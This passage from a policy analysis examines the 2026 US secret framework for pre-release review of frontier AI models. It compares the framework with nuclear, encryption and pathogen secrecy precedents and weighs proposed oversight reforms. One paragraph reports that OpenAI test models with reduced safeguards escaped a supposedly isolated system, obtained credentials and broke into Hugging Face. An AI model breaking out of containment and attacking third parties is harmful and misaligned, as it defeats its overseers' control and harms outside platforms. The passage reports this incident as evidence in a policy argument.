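| June 26 to July 9 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with the government's approval |
| From July 1 | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, after the Commerce Department lifted its controls |
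| From July 9 | GPT-5.6 | The public | OpenAI, after the administration cleared it |

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The administration met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework Trump had ordered. On August 4, White House staff explained it to a group of technology companies. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor. The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details.

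On September 9, more than two dozen organizations asked the president to release the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and that Congress needed those details to write its own AI law. The signers included Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation.

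Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority behind the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

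On October 30 the government gave Protect Democracy a list that described the documents without revealing their contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

- one seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31;
- one seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority;
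- 28 records, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model.

The government withheld all 60 pages. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some of the documents contained confidential business information, internal deliberations or legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments as of early November.

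The claim of grave damage is hard to reconcile with some of the government's other actions. Officials had already briefed several companies on the framework and, according to Semafor, had told them to expect a public event promoting it. The briefing may have left out the most sensitive parts, but the framework may also contain ordinary rules, such as deadlines and confidentiality terms, that officials could publish without helping an attacker.

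### What the executive branch gained

By mid-July the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The longest interruption lasted 18 days, whereas companies that wanted to export strong encryption waited for most of the 1990s. By early September OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra. If concentrating power means only that fewer people can use a technology, the June controls had little lasting effect on the public.

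Control over access to frontier models shifted further toward the government. Until June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which customers got early access to their most capable models. The 28 records show that the government then took part in those choices. They date from June 25 to September 17, an average of more than two a week, so the practice continued long after the crisis over Fable 5. In July, CNBC reported that a new federal program called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could use new models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

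However, the companies probably still propose the names, since the government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it received. The list of withheld records does not show how many customers officials rejected, if any, so officials might be making the real choices or approving nearly everyone the companies suggest.

Allen goes further and argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. The June letter and the clearance of GPT-5.6 partly support this. But the government is known to have forced only two models off the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it let both return.

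The government also gained knowledge, because it now expects to examine the strongest models before the public does. Outsiders may be learning less. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also contrasts the secret threshold for covered models with the old encryption controls, under which the key lengths that needed a license were public.

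Some of the worst abuses that critics describe are hypothetical. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes scenarios in which the White House gives early access to the Republican Party but not the Democrats, or blocks a company whose competitor had received investment from the president's family. The paper offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It argues that outsiders would not know about such abuses because the partners' names are secret.

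### Large developers and their partners

The June order hurt Anthropic, which had to withdraw its newest models three days after launching them and could offer them again only after making new commitments. OpenAI had to delay a general release by 13 days.

Large developers may have gained influence at the same time. They heard about the framework directly from the officials who wrote it. Anthropic is also drafting a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. If the government adopts the standard, a few of the largest companies will have helped decide when the government should act against one of them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that the benefits to a laboratory of being a trusted partner of the US government could outweigh the drawbacks. This is plausible, but no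 published figures show that a developer has won contracts or customers because of the review.

Amazon's role is better evidence of insider influence. Amazon took a private finding to a cabinet secretary, and about a day later the government restricted Anthropic's product. Rasser argues that letting unverified corporate claims decide public outcomes is "the very definition of capture". But Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too.

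The chosen partners benefited most clearly. About 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before everyone else. Organizations with Mythos 5 have a model with fewer restrictions than the one the public can use. De Mooy counted about 100 approved organizations in early August and found no published criteria for approval.

This advantage may be justified if the partners use it to fix software that millions of people depend on. Trump's order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. If officials have done this on a large scale, the program has spread the capability beyond big technology companies. Outsiders have no list of partners, so they can't compare the number of small hospitals in the program with the number of large banks.

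### Small and open-source developers

Smaller companies and those that publish their models generally did not take part in the administration's discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They cannot read the threshold that would make a model subject to review, so they may not know how to plan a release. Some people in the industry worry that these companies will not volunteer for a review they know so little about. That would weaken the review, since a dangerous model could come from one of them.

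The coalition fears that a framework shared only with the biggest companies will strengthen their hold on the market, but there are some reasons to doubt this. Trump's order tells agencies to let developers ask whether a model is covered, and does not limit this to large developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. Staff from Nvidia, a chipmaker whose chief executive favors open models, attended the August meetings.

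An exemption would spare many small developers a review that larger competitors face, but a company hoping to publish a very capable model could not tell from a news report whether it was exempt. No small developer is publicly known to have delayed or canceled a release because of the framework.

### Foreign users and allied governments

Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners, wherever they lived and whatever they did. For 18 days, neither a British hospital nor a Chinese intelligence officer could legally use Fable 5. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. Legion told the court that losing the models had significantly harmed its business because its Canadian teams depended on them.

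Since the controls were lifted, Anthropic has been working with the administration to expand Glasswing. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the company had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access.

Many critics fear that foreign customers will turn to Chinese models. Senator Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The increase reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched. The senators also mentioned an American company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, not directly from the export order.

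RUSI expects the restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or use open ones. In June the European Commission announced a plan for technological independence, and a group of British companies announced a national AI model. Both projects were probably under way before the June 12 letter, but the shutdown gave their supporters a useful example. A lasting shift away from American AI would show up in contracts and sales over several years.

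Allied governments still don't know how the US controls apply to them. In August it was unclear whether any of them could become a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain did learn of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported this winter, but through classified channels and at Washington's discretion.

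## How far the precedents carry over to frontier AI

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter because the model ran on computers the company controlled. No government could recall a bomb design or an encryption program that way, and stolen copies of the model's weights would have been just as hard to recall. How well the precedents fit AI therefore depends on whether a government wants to control the weights, training methods, or access to a running model.

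### Six features of the technologies

Bombs spread slowly and ciphers quickly, largely because of the technologies themselves. Six features help to explain the difference, and pathogens fall somewhere in between:

| Feature | Bombs | Ciphers | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and the plants that make them | Only a computer | Samples and secure laboratories, though germs also occur in nature |
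| Cost of copying | High, since every weapon needs new material | Almost nothing | Low for trained staff, because germs grow |
| Independent discovery | Easy for a rough design, hard for a working weapon | Common among mathematicians | Common, as with the two bird flu teams of 2011 |
| Foreign substitutes | Nine states have bombs and none sells them | 805 products from 35 countries by 1999 | Germs and laboratories in many countries |
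| First holder | A government | Governments, a firm and universities | Mostly publicly funded laboratories |
| Daily use by holders | Only to deter enemies | Banks, shops and ordinary people | A few thousand approved researchers |

Nuclear secrecy rules had two big advantages: bomb material was scarce, and hardly anyone outside government needed a bomb for their work. Where businesses did need nuclear knowledge, as utilities did for reactors, Congress began opening it up within eight years of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. Encryption controls had neither advantage by the late 1990s, when encryption was widely available and many businesses needed it.

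Frontier AI needs three columns of its own:

| Feature | Weights | Training methods | Access to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Many advanced chips to produce them, far fewer to run them | Few chips for small experiments, many to confirm the results | Chips and electricity that the provider controls |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing after a leak | The price of a conversation | Customers can't copy the model, but they can train rivals on its answers |
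| Independent discovery | Rivals train equivalent models | Likely, since many laboratories work on the same problems | Rivals soon sell something similar |
| Foreign substitutes | Chinese open-weight models | Research published abroad | Chinese services |
| First holder | Firms | Firms and universities | Firms |
| Daily use by holders | The developer's staff and systems | Research staff | Customers |

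Before a leak, a model's weights resemble bomb material, because they are expensive to produce and sit in a few guarded buildings. After a leak, they resemble a cipher, because they are easy to copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder, because 2.8 terabytes is over 40 times the memory of a good laptop. A thief would need servers, but many companies and every large intelligence service have those.

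The safety case for secrecy is therefore strongest for model weights. Keeping them secret would also shift power the least, because Anthropic and OpenAI already keep the weights of their best models private. A rule requiring this would mainly hurt firms that publish their weights and people who rely on those weights.

Training methods are closer to ciphers, in that more than one group may discover them. GCHQ and MIT independently found essentially the same encryption method a few years apart, and AI laboratories are all looking for ways to train better models with fewer chips. A ban on publishing would first affect university researchers, while company staff could keep using what they had discovered. Critics of secrecy expect insiders to gain this advantage.

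The nearest precedent for access to a running model is the permit that let companies see nuclear data in the 1950s. An engineer whose firm lost its permit still remembered what she had read, but a customer who loses access to a model keeps only its past answers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that either could cut off other countries, including its allies, within days. They add that the danger to those countries lies mostly in the future, because basic security failures still cause most break-ins. Even so, a government that controls access to AI has a stronger hold over each outsider than it had under the nuclear or encryption rules.

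Frontier AI also differs from nuclear technology in that firms developed it first. In 1946 the US government held most nuclear secrets and chose which companies could see them, whereas in 2026 it had to ask AI companies for access to theirs. The closest parallel is IBM, which discovered differential cryptanalysis and then kept it secret at the NSA's request. The arrangement suited both sides, and outsiders could not object because they did not know about it.

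Finally, a stored bomb does nothing until someone uses it, but developers run their unreleased models every day. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated system. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most capable of them had not yet been released to the public. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they contain them. Keeping outsiders away does not prevent accidents or crimes by insiders. The anthrax letters are a precedent from biology, if the FBI was right that a cleared Army scientist sent them.

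### How long the leads lasted

The length of a lead matters to both sides of the argument, since it sets how long the public is protected and how long the holder has the advantage. The dates of four older leads can be set beside a rough estimate for AI:

| Capability | First holder | Who caught up | Lead | Who could use it then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | One more government |
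| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, about 1969 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 7 years | Anyone who read the paper |
| Practical public-key method | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years | Anyone who read the paper |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years | Any codebreaker who read the paper |
| Completing about half of a simulated break-in | Closed AI models, early 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Anyone with enough servers and the published weights |

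The estimate for AI combines two results that Woodward and Rogoyski report. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network. In July British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, or 53 percent of the way. If the two exercises are comparable, the open model performed about as well in July as the closed ones had early in the year. That gap matches the guesses of several months that Scher and others have made using different methods.

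This is one skill, though, and the gap was wider on the hardest tasks. The best American models reached step 28.5 on the same network and finished it six or seven times in ten, compared with once for Kimi K3. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. The leading closed models gained full control, the worst outcome for a victim, on about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so these scores measure what the models can do, and a paying customer would get less. These results show only that the closed models still led at exploiting flaws in July.

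The older leads lasted longest when outsiders did not know there was anything to find. Only a small circle knew of differential cryptanalysis, so hardly anyone else was looking for it. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb could work, and the Soviet Union had one in four years. AI companies advertise what their models can do, and each sale gives rivals more evidence. When OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December that they had found weaknesses in current cryptography, they kept the methods secret but revealed that the weaknesses exist, which makes their secret more like the bomb after Hiroshima than like GCHQ's.

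A lead of a few months is still useful because it can give software companies time to fix many flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about a month before another company matched it, and for about three months before Kimi K3 appeared. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of a year or two over China so that the United States would have time to be careful. The estimated lead of four to six months is much shorter, though the estimate leaves out anything that laboratories in either country have not released.

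The same figures are a reason to avoid long secrecy terms. Ordinary classification lasts ten years by default, which is 20 to 30 times the estimated lead. Foreign rivals would soon have an equivalent of any method classified for that long, and the secrecy would then mainly keep it from the American public. For the same reason, secrecy about any one model is unlikely to keep its capabilities in a few hands for long. The power to decide who gets new models first lasts much longer, because every release renews it.

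### What reviews of the analogies conclude

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons usually object that AI has thousands more uses than a bomb, and that inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. They add that companies lead AI research, whereas governments led nuclear research, and that experts disagree about AI's dangers, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb's. Hatz replies that the differences are instructive too, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

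Hatz's reply is a good defense of studying the history, but it doesn't justify citing the small number of nuclear states as evidence that secrecy would work for AI. That argument works only if the two technologies are alike.

The works Hatz reviewed offer little support for classification. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that a secret AI project would leak its key ideas about as fast as the Manhattan Project did, even with security as strict as Los Alamos's. Rivals would then stay close behind, and a developer would not have the comfortable lead Aschenbrenner hopes for, so it could not plan to leave safety research until the last stretch and then do it at leisure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts to put nuclear energy under international control in the 1940s, argue that secrecy can harm an organization's own deliberation and the trust that countries need to cooperate.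 One of those attempts was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations. According to another study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

Zaidi and Dafoe also admit that the bomb is a single case. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without secrecy, or without Stalin.

Scholars who look to export controls are more hopeful, mainly because of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the supply chain for advanced chips with the list of nuclear equipment that a group of supplier countries controls. Each nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Belfield expected another jump of that size to be possible by 2030, which would need tens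 of millions of chips and as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Under Belfield's plan, countries could import the best chips only if they joined an inspection system.

Belfield says the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or ways to spread training across many sites. The first has partly happened, which is why Scher's team wanted to restrict research as well as computing power. Chip controls may therefore keep the very largest models in a few hands while any given dangerous ability takes less and less computing power to build. In Kemp's history of the centrifuge, supplier controls likewise mattered until ordinary engineering caught up. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, and a state that obtains finished weights can skip the training that the controls were meant to prevent.

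The June 2026 order is a more recent test of controls on access. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the order as proof that dependence on American models is a real risk, and advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve. A single interruption of 18 days is arguably thin evidence for a long-term strategy, but American encryption controls had a similar effect over a longer period, when foreign banks turned to suppliers like Brokat. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that relying on open-weight models is politically risky, and the strongest ones now come from China, the other country they worry about depending on.

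### Hazard levels and published criteria

Since the June order, lawmakers and advocacy groups have proposed ways to manage dangerous models without leaving the decisions to a few officials and companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a Senate framework, borrows openly from nuclear and biological rules. Under it, the federal standards institute, NIST, would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to sort AI models into hazard levels and list the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

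Public levels would be a clear improvement on the secret threshold in Trump's June framework because a small developer could read them and plan a release. The Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities are an encouraging precedent, but they rest largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which an inspector can measure, and AI has no such quantity. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's plan for federal evaluations in June 2026, pointed out that there are no agreed ways to measure AI's dangers and that the government would develop them with the companies it was evaluating.

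Published limits can also go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption did years before officials raised it for everyone. The list of dangerous germs still has no public criteria for removing an agent. AI hazard levels would need a rule for moving models down as well as up, because an ability that only one company's model has may be available for download within months.

Critics also want criteria for choosing the trusted partners. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the administration was regularly holding up releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish a list of the functions that qualify an organization for early access. The tests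 that models must pass could stay classified.

The select agent rules are a precedent for publishing the criteria for access, because the law itself lists who may not handle dangerous germs. The terms of the 1997 key recovery licenses were also public, yet they favored companies that were willing to build what the government wanted. Publishing criteria prevents secret favoritism, but a government can still write criteria that favor some companies.

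### Examiners inside the companies

Under the Senate framework, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check safeguards while a model was still being built. The framework compares this to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties. On-site examiners might have noticed that OpenAI's test system was not isolated, which a review before public release could easily miss.

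The examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content or business decisions, a limit that matters to anyone who fears political pressure on the companies. But the framework has no procedure for companies to appeal an examiner's findings and does not require examiners to publish them, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were respecting the limit. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a broader approach. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), its six principles address other harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones.

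The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, shows why examiners should be separate from the agency that wants the technology. The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar fault in Trump's June order, which lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. The federation suggests having government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, assess the evaluations. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

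However, an assessor with no stake in the developers may still have one in the government. Those centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. KMS Fusion's early experience is a reason for caution about government laboratories too, since officials kept the company from seeing data that Livermore's scientists were using for a competing method.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require each very large developer to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted material, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Verifiers would have a conflict of interest because the developers they inspect would hire them, though the government could revoke a lax verifier's license.

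In a September letter, ARI and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Keeping the states involved would let them act if the federal government favored a company. But the dispute over the bird flu papers shows a drawback of dividing authority, because nobody there could enforce a compromise.

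### Expiry dates, courts and Congress

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants the power to be temporary. It also wants officials to disclose every restriction, courts to hear challenges from affected parties, and perhaps Congress to be able to override the president. These rules would apply whatever law the president used, and would cover open-weight models.

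Automatic expiry has a good record, as Clinton's 25-year rule showed, but agencies have largely avoided the one-year limit on patent secrecy orders by renewing thousands of them. An AI restriction would need to expire soon because rivals catch up quickly, and renewing it would have to require new evidence or someone else's consent.

A government can disclose that it has made information secret without revealing the dangerous part. In 2001 the Energy Department announced that it had classified information about the SILEX process, but it did not reveal how the process worked. The Commerce Department could have published a similar notice in June, giving its legal basis and the kind of danger it feared.

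Courts would be a weaker check than they seem unless Congress set deadlines. The government's case against *The Progressive* took nearly seven months from filing to dismissal, and Bernstein's case took about four years to reach an appeals court ruling. Both took longer than open models' estimated lag behind closed ones, so a developer could win in court after its model was no longer worth restricting. Lawsuits can still put pressure on the government by embarrassing it, but it is hard to tell whether Legion's suit helped end the June controls, because the Commerce Department was already negotiating with Anthropic.

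Congress cannot override a restriction it doesn't know about. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to be kept informed, and that precedent favors giving an AI committee the same right. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal takes a smaller step. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models and within 360 days send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, which could include nationalization. The paper praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously, which is unsurprising because MIRI wants to halt the race to build it.

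Congress can also investigate companies without passing a new law. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Hawley wrote to Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in. Such an investigation puts pressure on a company, but it depends on one chairman's interest and comes after the damage.

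The Joint Committee's record also shows that access to secrets is not enough for effective oversight, since its members usually favored the technology they oversaw. The committee was most useful as a check when it let outsiders take part, as in its public hearings on fallout.
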